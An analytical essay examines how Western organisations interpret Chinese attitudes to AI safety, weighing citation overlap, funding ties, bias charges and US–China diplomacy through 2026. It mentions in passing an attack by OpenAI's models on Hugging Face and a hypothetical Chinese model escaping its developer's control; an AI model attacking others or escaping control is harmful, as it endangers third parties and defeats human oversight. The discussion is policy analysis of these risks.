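The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 governments and international bodies, China's among them. Its writing group of 24 includes Ng of Concordia AI and Singer of Carnegie. The Carnegie Endowment is also among the reviewers, and Andrew Yao, whose views both organizations have explained to Western readers, is a senior adviser. The contributor list does not show who wrote which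 passage, but two people could hardly steer a report of this size, and it makes no policy recommendations. Still, anyone who cites it to confirm what Concordia AI or Carnegie says about China should know that both contributed to it.

Singer's 2025 paper on CnAISDA mentioned Ng's work on the first edition in its account of how Chinese experts joined the international discussion. A year later, Singer was in the same writing group.

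The show notes to Labenz's interview with Tse illustrate the overlap. Of their 11 links, eight lead to things that Concordia AI or its staff wrote, or helped to write or run, including a job advertisement. Of the other three, Ng helped write one, the International AI Safety Report, and Tse had signed another, the Shanghai Consensus.

Readers also judge an article's credibility by where it was published. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, rates Tse's article three out of five for credibility based on its publication in *Time*, and has not checked the article's claims.

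Western writing on AI safety also circulates in China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at GovAI, examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. About 85 percent neither endorsed nor attacked the essay they described, and only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was central to all four essays. Coverage of two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each. One financial outlet published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

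A Chinese scientist may read a Western warning about deceptive AI and repeat it at a conference. An interpreter translates the speech, and a Western advocate cites it as a sign that China has reached the same conclusion. The scientist may be sincere, but the argument came from the West, so repeating it adds little evidence that it is right. It does show that someone in China found it persuasive.

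Members of the circle that AI Frontiers' article describes helped produce it. Guest suggested the idea and supervised the project, and Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the CnAISDA paper with Guest, commented on it. The article relies on Sheehan's research to explain how foreign ideas might reach Chinese regulators, then suggests that tech commentators "may have significant influence" on policymakers. Sheehan's case histories show a smaller influence, with journalists and scholars adding to rules that the leadership already wanted.

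The practical remedy is to count original sources instead of citations. For example, three citations from two organizations, in Concordia AI's newsletter, *Time*, and MIRI's memo, all refer to the same speech by Ding Xuexiang at Davos. MIRI's memo cites a video of the speech.

### Evidence of changed minds

Citations show that people used the interpreters' work, but not that it changed their views. MIRI, for example, would presumably want a treaty whatever Concordia AI had published. Measuring influence would require knowing what readers thought before and after, and no one seems to have published a survey of Western safety researchers or officials on this. A researcher could run one without much difficulty by giving one group Tse's article and another the matching newsletter items with their caveats, then asking both how likely they think China is to slow down for the sake of safety.

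The available evidence is scattered testimony. Labenz comes closest to describing a changed mind when he says the evidence Tse presented suggests a very different picture from what many in the West assume. But he already doubted that assumption, and had hoped to attend a conference in China that summer.

His account of what other people thought is more reliable. At The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, he had just heard people, including technical staff at leading AI companies, take for granted that China would never slow down. This was about two months after Tse's article, so either they had not read it or it had not convinced them. A year later, when Concordia AI briefed OpenAI, American researchers were still asking how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, though they had at least begun to treat it as a question.

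Clark's example shows the risk of guessing someone's politics from what they cite, since he could welcome a Chinese safety report and still want America to stay ahead. A month before his newsletter item, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and that it also had to get safety right. Because the testimony came first, it can't show whether the report changed his views.

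Other writers doubt that words alone will have much effect on American leaders. A researcher who co-wrote *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, speaking personally, did not expect those leaders to take Premier Li Qiang's speeches about safety seriously while Chinese companies' safety practices lagged. In this view, Chinese appeals for cooperation would be more credible if Beijing made its leading developers write and follow safety policies like those of Western companies.

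Western safety readers cite the interpreters when questions about China come up in online discussions. When a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether American safety advocates had any contact with Chinese ones, another named Concordia AI as one of the main links and called it very careful about its positioning. In a different discussion, someone claimed that China had vastly less of an AI safety community than the West, and another participant quoted *The State of AI Safety in China*, which found that Chinese scientists were publishing nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month. Without a comparable Western figure, that number doesn't show how the two communities compare.

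An effect on policy would be even harder to establish. On 8 May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander called for a dialogue, and within weeks Trump and Xi had agreed to hold one. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because their article says that both governments were reportedly already considering the subject and that Mythos had changed the administration's thinking. Memoirs, released records or interviews with the American officials who prepared the summit might one day show whether any of them had read Sheehan, Singer or Tse, and whether it made a difference.

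## Checking the interpretations against what China later did

An event tests an interpretation only if someone offered the interpretation beforehand and a rival interpretation would have led readers to expect a different outcome. By that standard, most news from Beijing is a weak test. The failed talks in Geneva, Xi Jinping's visit to WAIC and China's reaction to an American call to slow AI development are better tests, although interpreters still explain each of them in several ways.

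### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California the previous November. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times two years later that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back.

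That same month, the Carnegie Council had inferred from Chinese awareness of frontier risks that international coordination was possible. The Geneva talks were evidence against that inference. Matt Sheehan claimed that Chinese views were changing quickly three months after the talks, so he was not forecasting their outcome. But the talks suggest that little of the change he described had reached the negotiators.

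Official statements were no better a guide to what China would do. Xi's 2023 initiative called for human control of AI, but Chinese officials in Geneva later dismissed the subject.

American officials have since explained the failure differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thought they found extreme risks abstract because they were focused on spreading AI through the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its dangers. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May 2026,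 that Beijing had at first resisted putting AI safety on the leaders' agenda, partly out of anger at export controls, but then realized it had little to lose by talking.

If Sullivan is right that the danger seemed abstract to Chinese officials, a frightening new model should change their minds, whereas officials who were mainly bargaining should keep bringing up chips whatever the models can do. The accounts of the Geneva talks aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they are largely American recollections and because a delegation can doubt a risk and want chips at the same time.

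In November 2024, about six months after the Geneva talks, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This showed that anyone who had concluded from Geneva that Beijing would accept no limits on AI was wrong. But the agreement did not require either government to believe in the risk of runaway AI or any company to change a product.

### Xi at WAIC

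None of the main readings from 2024 or 2025 depended on whether Xi would go to WAIC, so his appearance there in July 2026 did not confirm any of them. It did make outdated Sheehan's 2023 argument, based partly on state media's silence, that Xi was not closely managing AI regulation. Xi has now associated himself with the subject by speaking at the country's main AI event, though the speech does not show that he directs specific rules.

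Interpreters then disagreed about whether safety or diplomacy mattered more in the speech. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), in the Indian newspaper The Daily Jagran, emphasized the diplomacy. Xi promoted open-source AI, offered help to developing countries and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He wanted a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country. China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that month. Its 29 member countries included no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

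Xi may have given this speech because he fears AI, because he wants allies, or both. What the ministries did next is more informative, but it is hard to tell whether the speech prompted it. TC260 released a new version of its safety framework that September, as it had in the two previous years, so it would probably have done so even if Xi hadn't gone to Shanghai. A yearly schedule doesn't explain the CAC's warning about loss of control and biological risks the same month. However, the warning followed months of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and either could have prompted it.

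### A refusal and a warning in the same days

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American laboratories to slow down. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported in the *Financial Times* that he wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China. He proposed restricting Chinese access to advanced chips and acting against distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's output.

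Chinese state media harshly criticized Amodei's proposal. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, quoted an unnamed expert who thought his motives were mainly commercial, and *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*'s claim that Amodei and the executives who backed him aimed "to blunt China's AI advance". Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, said on the Trivium China Podcast that the government had also issued a diplomatic statement rejecting a coordinated slowdown.

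That weekend China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that one was the threat to the political regime's security. Others ranged from cyberattacks and data theft to military conflict. Olcott and colleagues considered the essay one of the most comprehensive warnings yet from a senior Chinese authority.

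Readers might have concluded that China dismisses AI risk if they saw only the newspapers, or that it is alarmed if they saw only the minister's essay. *China Daily* alone supports both impressions. It also argued that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned dialogue between them.

Chen's purpose is uncertain too. A person close to Chinese regulators told the *Financial Times* that the essay was meant to signal to Washington that there was room to discuss AI at the coming summit. Schaefer thought it also indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy. Chen may also have written about threats to the regime simply because, as a security minister, that is his job. Because ministers' essays probably take more than a day to write and approve, he may not have been answering Amodei, even though commentators discussed the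 two together.

### Competing explanations of the September response

Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. On this reading, the state newspapers objected to a plan that treated Chinese AI as a danger to contain, and Western readers who noticed only their tone missed how much AI regulation Beijing was planning. She also sees open-weight models as part of China's geopolitical position. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, now build on Chinese ones, so Beijing has much to lose from restrictions on open-weight releases.

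Xiao Qian, a vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the *Financial Times* that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed. They wanted to manage frontier risks with Americans, but Amodei's essay suggested there was less room for this than they had expected. She thought tying the subject to national security made cooperation harder. Her institute had taken part in informal talks with Americans, so she knows the experts' mood firsthand but also has an interest in keeping such talks going.

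Schaefer was explaining the government's response and Xiao the experts', so both can be right. A person familiar with regulators' thinking gave Olcott and colleagues another explanation, that strict controls would not serve China's interests while the country was still catching up. Executives and investors at leading companies said there was hardly any serious discussion of catastrophic risk. One executive said Chinese developers generally assume that an American company will build AGI first and will have to answer the ethical questions. Graham Webster had heard much the same in Shanghai in 2025. If officials think this way, Beijing would have rejected a slowdown however tactfully Amodei had proposed it.

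Sheehan had offered another possibility in May, when he told ChinaTalk that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. People involved in version 2.0 of TC260's framework had told him as much the previous autumn. He heard that some officials saw Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken by it. An undecided government might well publish an attack on a safety proposal and a warning about AI within days of each other, but almost any mixture of signals would fit this explanation.

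Concordia AI's brief of 23 September covered TC260's new framework, the pacing proposal and the coming talks, and led with the framework. Like Schaefer, Concordia gave its readers domestic regulation to weigh against the newspapers' reaction. But the framework is voluntary, so it can't show that Beijing would accept a slowdown.

The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should follow | What would count against it |
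|---|---|---|
| China accepts the risk but not the blame (Schaefer) | More rules at home, and interest in limits that treat China as an equal | Beijing also refuses limits that bind both countries equally |
| Amodei's terms narrowed the room for cooperation (Xiao) | Experts make more progress when Americans drop those terms | A proposal without those terms gets the same reception |
| Strict controls must wait until China catches up (the *Financial Times*'s source) | Warnings without costly requirements | Regulators hold back a competitive Chinese model over a frontier risk |
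| Officials have not decided (Sheehan, in May) | Different agencies keep sending different signals | Several ministries adopt one policy and enforce it |

The most informative observation would be the CAC blocking a leading company's model release because the model had failed a test for loss of control or biological misuse. That would be strong evidence against the catching-up explanation, since China would be holding back one of its own leading companies while still behind. It would also support Schaefer's claim about domestic regulation, but not her view of what Beijing would accept from Washington.

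To tell the explanations in the table apart, someone would have to propose a slowdown that binds both countries and leaves out chips and distillation. Amodei's essay was a poor test because he combined the slowdown with measures against China, so a refusal is compatible with all of the explanations. The Trump administration has also rejected pacing, so a better test is unlikely for now.

Schaefer also thinks a major security incident might change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases, but she expects China would then close itself off and keep quiet about what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. Her prediction of secrecy would clearly be wrong if Beijing promptly told Washington about a Chinese model that had escaped its developer's control.

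### The US–China AI dialogue in 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had "pretty low expectations" of tangible results. He thought the American side was pushing the subject, and he was especially doubtful about a hotline that the two governments would use as soon as something went wrong. After the summit, Concordia AI reported that Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic" about the new dialogue. Sheehan's caution looked justified through mid-September. The governments had held no formal talks on AI since the summit, and people familiar with discussions inside the US government expected very little from the leaders' next meeting.

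On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of it. Four days later, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the Chinese commerce ministry had announced the two countries' first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier, outside the trade consultations.

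Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round in November. The two sides used different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while Xinhua's English report used "artificial intelligence".

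Anyone who had taken the newspapers' attacks on Amodei as proof that Beijing would not discuss AI risk was therefore proved wrong within two weeks. The sceptics were too pessimistic about a channel, but so far the two sides have mostly just agreed to have one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a grand bargain or arms control treaty was very unlikely, and Sheehan had said something similar in May.

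The later contacts did differ from Geneva. Xi wanted the chip controls loosened, and in November the United States tightened them three days before he met Trump again, but the contacts continued. That weakens the view that Beijing won't discuss AI risk while the controls are in place. It doesn't show that Chinese officials have come to fear runaway AI, because Gewirtz's explanation that they lose little by talking fits just as well.

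Some Chinese commentary had also become much more specific than anything Americans remember from Geneva. In early October Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for November:

- which situations count as major risks, and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control
- which incidents each government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
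- how to involve China fully and bring in more countries

The account quoted someone connected with the Chinese negotiators as saying that there had been little time in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in the next round. Such commentary doesn't commit the government. But the writer treated an escaped model as a practical problem that needs a reporting deadline, whereas the officials in Geneva had reportedly found the idea almost theoretical.

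#### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the Peru accord from nuclear weapons to every major military operation. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

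The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had used similar words at the White House in September. Roytburg noticed that those words echoed speeches at the UN Security Council the day before, but they also repeat Xi's own 2023 initiative. Readers who know the 2023 text will be slower to see the phrase as a concession. Without a written agreement, outsiders can't tell whether Xi accepted the specific commitment Bessent described or repeated a familiar position that Bessent interpreted generously.

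It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen seems to have been separate from it. Around 21 November, United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due that month. There seem to be no later reports that the session was held or that the governments cancelled it.

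Bessent had said earlier in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to the technical exchange that Sheehan recommended in May and July. Abiri also wanted the next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. If a session did take place, it would be useful to know who took part. He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade talks, led the Chinese side in September, and Western interpreters have studied his team far less closely than Chinese AI scientists and regulators.

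### Expert concern, official speech and state action

Chinese scientists have shown concern about frontier risk throughout, from the joint warnings before Geneva to Xiao's disappointment in 2026, but the Geneva talks still failed. Official statements have become more specific, particularly the CAC's September warning, but the call for human control has hardly changed since 2023, even though some talks failed and others were productive. The scientists' concern and the official statements can both be sincere and still be poor predictors of what the state will do.

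The state has acted mainly on other risks. In April 2026, regulators finalized rules on human-like AI that address addiction and effects on minors. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan placed these rules in a pattern he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, the Party first controlled online speech, then used the technology to boost the economy, and only later dealt with wider social effects. He dates the control phase for AI to 2021–2023 and thinks the third phase is just beginning, with security and jobs likely to come next. He bases the pattern on one earlier technology, and "govern" is broad enough to cover almost any new rule. It would be more useful to forecast which harm regulators will address first and by when.

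China's standards bodies may give an earlier indication. Sheehan was following a new working group, led by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, on AI safety and security standards. A standard that specified tests for dangerous capabilities would be a larger step than another warning, and a requirement to pass those tests before release would be larger still.

Later events also offer some evidence on a disagreement between Sheehan and Gewirtz. Sheehan suggested, calling the idea "half-baked", that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because they feel less threatened by foreign terrorist groups. Gewirtz disagreed. He thought the Party intensely feared outside threats but had assumed that AI added little to existing dangers, and that this assumption might be changing. Four months later the CAC flagged biological risks. China's view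 of foreign terrorists had probably not changed much over one summer, while the models had improved considerably, so the warning fits Gewirtz's explanation better. But drafters under the CAC had already written about terrorists and biological weapons in 2025, and a regulator can list a risk without deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

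## Charges of bias from sceptics and enthusiasts, and the replies

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. An interpreter who disagrees with him may be wrong about Beijing without being biased. Anyone who alleges bias has to show that the interpreter's employer, funders, contacts or readers distort their reporting.

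Few people seem to have accused a named interpreter of bias in print. Alex Colville's criticism of Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan comes closest, and neither is known to have replied. Other critics criticize optimists in general, Washington, or the Chinese scientists whom interpreters quote. If these critics are right, some of the interpreters' evidence is weaker than it seems.

### Chinese scientists and the Chinese state

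Sceptics have long complained that hopeful Westerners mistake a few voices for Chinese policy. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post from the early days of ChatGPT, dismissed a Chinese AI guideline as "a PR statement" of the kind Beijing issues after any international event. Some readers had taken the guideline as a sign that China might join a treaty to limit AI, and the post judged that none of them understood China well. It cited as evidence that nobody in China was talking about the guideline, while many were complaining about Baidu's chatbot. This is weak evidence, because few people in any country talk about technical guidelines, including ones that regulators later enforce.

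The post did not accuse any interpreter, and the interpreters' detailed work mostly avoids the mistake. The Carnegie Endowment called the people behind CnAISDA "policy entrepreneurs", a term for people who try to influence a government rather than speak for it. The *China x AI Reference list* warns readers about any source that claims "China does X". But Sheehan's 2024 headline about China's changing views did roughly that, so the complaint applies to some of the interpreters' titles.

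The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, made almost the opposite complaint in May 2026, shortly after Zeng Yi and Xue Lan spoke at a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol. Its *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) presents them as veteran voices of Chinese state media, not independent academics. In a 2022 *China Daily* article, Zeng used one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans, and *Global Times* has featured him at least four times since 2023. Xue appeared in those two newspapers at least six times in 2024 and 2025. He also advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance.

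The institute didn't accuse any of the interpreters, but they rely on both Zeng and Xue. Concordia AI has interviewed Zeng and hosted Xue, and Carnegie counts Xue among the experts who built CnAISDA. Readers can check most of the institute's evidence because the articles are public. At least one of its dates is wrong. It places a television interview with Xue less than three months before the panel, but the gap was 14 months. The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, and its report is largely an attack on opponents of data centres.

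The appearances show that the authorities find Zeng and Xue acceptable, but are little evidence of whether the two men believe what they say. Zeng was not simply repeating a Party slogan when he signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Neither man seems to have replied.

The two complaints are hard to combine, because warnings from marginal experts reveal little about policy, while warnings from experts who speak for the state reveal at least what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. A sceptic could coherently argue that Xue carries Beijing's message abroad without influencing decisions at home, but would need evidence about his role in both places.

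### What independence means in Beijing

Sceptics could also argue that Concordia AI depends on the Chinese government's tolerance and so can't report freely. No named critic appears to have published this charge with evidence. Maxwell described Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI alongside American measures against Chinese AI, but quoted nobody who called its briefing biased.

The best grounds for the charge come from Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse. On *The Cognitive Revolution*, he called it an "independent social enterprise" and described how its staff take part in national standards committees, advise government bodies and help leading laboratories write safety frameworks. Chinese officials could end much of this work by no longer inviting them. The host of the Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* also introduced Concordia AI as independent, a description that leaves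 unclear whom it is independent of.

Concordia AI's staff have Western ties too. Tse is a policy affiliate at GovAI and advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release its early language models. Kwan Yee Ng is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and previously worked with the scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University. A Chinese official could just as fairly complain that Concordia AI needs Western approval. It has to keep both sides talking, so it has reason to be tactful towards both.

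Concordia AI's test results are evidence against the strongest version of the charge. The Cognitive Revolution pointed out that Concordia AI publishes its low safety scores for Chinese models in both Chinese and English without apparent difficulty. The scores are less embarrassing for China than they sound, because most of the gap between Chinese and American models disappears when OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded. Chinese regulators also want companies to fix models that are easy to jailbreak, so publishing the scores may help the regulators. The scores show that Concordia AI can criticize companies, which is easier than criticizing officials.

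The headlines on Concordia AI's newsletter site give a rough idea of the balance. Of the 12 posts from 22 May to 29 October 2026, two had plainly bad news in their headlines, one about stagnating safety against loss of control and the other about rising risk indices. A third headline was about whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. None of the 12 criticized a Chinese regulator or official. Headlines leave out a great deal, and Concordia AI did call the enforcement of AI rules uneven in its 2025 annual report. But the pattern fits an organization that reports bad news about models more prominently than bad news about the government.

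Concordia AI concluded that a ministerial meeting at WAIC 2025 had focused mainly on cooperation among developing countries. That finding would disappoint a reader hoping for talks on frontier risk, so it doesn't fit the charge that Concordia AI reports only encouraging signs.

### Why independent Chinese safety work has almost no money

Chinese law and funding also limit how independent a safety organization can be. In October 2026 ChinaTalk published an article on these limits by a writer who had lived in Beijing. The writer rejects the claim that Chinese people are inherently less worried about AI, and also the claim, repeated whenever a leader gives a speech about safety, that China has been won over to it. The writer had met talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but there were hardly any jobs. The writer sees lack of money as the main obstacle,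 with "basically no money" for independent safety work in China.

China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for the whole field. The Charity Law of 2016 makes that less likely because it requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places charitable work under the Party's leadership. Donors mostly support causes the state already approves of, such as health and education, which received 62 percent of donations in 2023.

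Foreign money is even harder to use. Under a second law from 2016, foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits once got 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but came to get a similar share from within China in the years after the law.

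Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk's writer estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, which is roughly 0.04 to 0.11 percent of the American total. The same share of Chinese giving would be about $9 million to $23 million. The comparison is crude because it sets a Western estimate against one year of American donations, but it suggests that China's independent AI safety field would be small even if Chinese donors cared about the subject as much as Western donors do. EconoTimes cautioned that broad donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers, and nobody seems to have measured that directly.

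The lack of money is also partly political. Beijing encourages private donors to support education, and it could do the same for AI safety if it wanted independent organizations in the field. The lack of money is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese scientists think, but it is some evidence of what the government is willing to let others do.

People who want to work on safety in China mostly have to work at a state-backed institute, a university or a business. More than 6,000 companies have official approval to launch AI products, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and a small industry sells help with the paperwork. Concordia AI's paid evaluation for DeepSeek looks less unusual in this setting, since an organization that avoided both the government and the companies would have few other ways to support itself.

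### Who pays the interpreters

DigiChina gives the clearest statement of its funding, though it doesn't give amounts. It names the Ford Foundation as a major funder, and earlier support came from an AI ethics initiative of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

ChinaTalk said in a May 2026 job notice that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had "created CSET" and was set to fund more work on the United States, China and AI. Georgetown University established CSET, so "created" presumably means that Coefficient Giving paid to get it started. The notice isn't a grant record and doesn't show how much of CSET's budget comes from Coefficient Giving today.

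ChinaTalk encouraged its readers to apply to Coefficient Giving and mentioned that it had named CSET its first think tank of the year. This shows friendly relations, but it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving pays ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk calls itself "a reader-supported publication" in a notice accompanying guest writer Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, though that phrase doesn't rule out other income. It also told readers that Wang holds positions at Carnegie and GovAI. Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI relies on voluntary payments from subscribers.

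Concordia AI has disclosed that DeepSeek commissioned one of its reports, and on what terms. This disclosure doesn't show how much of its income comes from Chinese companies, foreign donors or government work. ChinaTalk's article on money describes China's independent safety organizations as generally "thinly staffed or financially opaque". Concordia AI could answer the charge of financial opacity by publishing its main sources of income and the approximate share from each.

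Funding ties raise questions of bias because a donor can press for a conclusion, or an analyst can avoid one that might lose them the next grant. But donors also choose people who already agree with them, so an analyst's conclusions can match a donor's views even if the money didn't change the analyst's mind. Donors can also influence which subjects get attention. ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, said on its podcast that funders focused on existential risk pay less attention to cyberattacks and job losses, because neither is existential.

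CSET's funding from Coefficient Giving does not by itself establish whether its work is biased. Someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated could suspect that the money leads CSET to exaggerate it too. Someone who favours engagement with China could suspect that CSET's readers in Washington lead it to exaggerate the threat from China. To support either charge, a critic would need to compare the same analysts' work before and after a grant, for example, or funded and unfunded accounts of the same document.

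Readers can't always infer the content of a work from its sponsor. The Cognitive Revolution listed Anthropic's Claude among the sponsors of its interview with Tse. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on chips for China, but the host, Nathan Labenz, used his introduction to question the assumptions about China that Americans use to justify such controls. Sponsors may still matter in other cases, but this one shows why critics need to read the work as well as the list of donors.

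### The charge of treating China as a rival first

Enthusiasts argue that Americans understate Chinese concern because they see China as a competitor. Tse wrote in *Time* that the argument "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" pervades American policy and technology circles. He named no think tank or newsletter. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China more mildly criticized people who took Beijing's dismissive response to Anthropic's proposed slowdown as proof that the Chinese government ignores the risks. Like Tse, she was criticizing a common view rather than a particular interpreter.

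The charge is plausible for CSET and ChinaTalk, since both write mainly for people in and around the American government. In ChinaTalk's episode before the May 2026 summit, Schneider predicted that Chinese laboratories would soon need to do "more testing than just checking if you're saying anti-party stuff". The joke left out most of what China's chatbot standard covers, including discrimination, privacy and medical advice.

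In the same episode, however, Sheehan explained why Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks lags far behind American companies'. Chinese regulators already require so many checks that companies don't add voluntary ones, whereas American companies have faced few requirements and focused on voluntary testing. Enthusiasts would not welcome this finding, but Sheehan did not accuse Chinese developers of indifference. He wanted the United States to help improve Chinese testing to protect itself.

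ChinaTalk has also covered Chinese worries unrelated to overtaking America. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quoted at length from a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within a year. He kept working on the technology because other companies would end his career even if he stopped. He also feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. These fears are about jobs and concentrated power, so a safety reader who counts only loss of control as AI risk would not see Liu as worried about it.

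Ding doesn't fit neatly on either side. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, he repeated his view that Western observers overestimated Chinese AI, which would make him look like an enthusiast if quoted alone. He sounded more like a sceptic when he said that, although some Chinese researchers did worry about AGI, the discussion was less robust and deep than in the West. Of the roughly 20 Chinese language models he had looked at, about half came with a section on ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias and toxic content.

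### Ding's dispute with Anthropic

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible worlds in 2028. In one the United States has a commanding lead in AI, and in the other China keeps pace, which leads to "authoritarian AI leadership". Anthropic recommended doing more to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories. About two weeks later Ding criticised the paper in issue 360 of his newsletter ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, questioning seven of its assumptions.

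Ding's main objection is about timing. Anthropic assumed that transformative AI would arrive within about two years and that a military could put a new capability into use "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, as he found in his research on more than ten of them. Electricity, for example, changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own advanced chip industry.

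He also doubted that China would beat America at using AI if its models were as good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. He thought the choice between an American and a Chinese world was false, because supply chains are already mixed. The American search company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

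Anthropic argued that a large American lead would be safer because close competition discourages companies from being careful. This assumption, which is in a footnote, matters most to safety readers. Ding was not convinced, and cited a theoretical paper which found that adding teams to a race can reduce the danger in some conditions. But that result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it supports him only indirectly. He also warned that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic said it wanted. The United States tightened them in November and the two governments kept talking, so any damage was not immediate.

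Ding conceded "some validity" in the worry that the Chinese government could get early access to a model that finds software flaws, because Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities might require it, though he noted the rules are ambiguous. On distillation, he relied partly on Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories copy its models. He also compares Anthropic to a church throughout the piece, which is at odds with his request for good faith.

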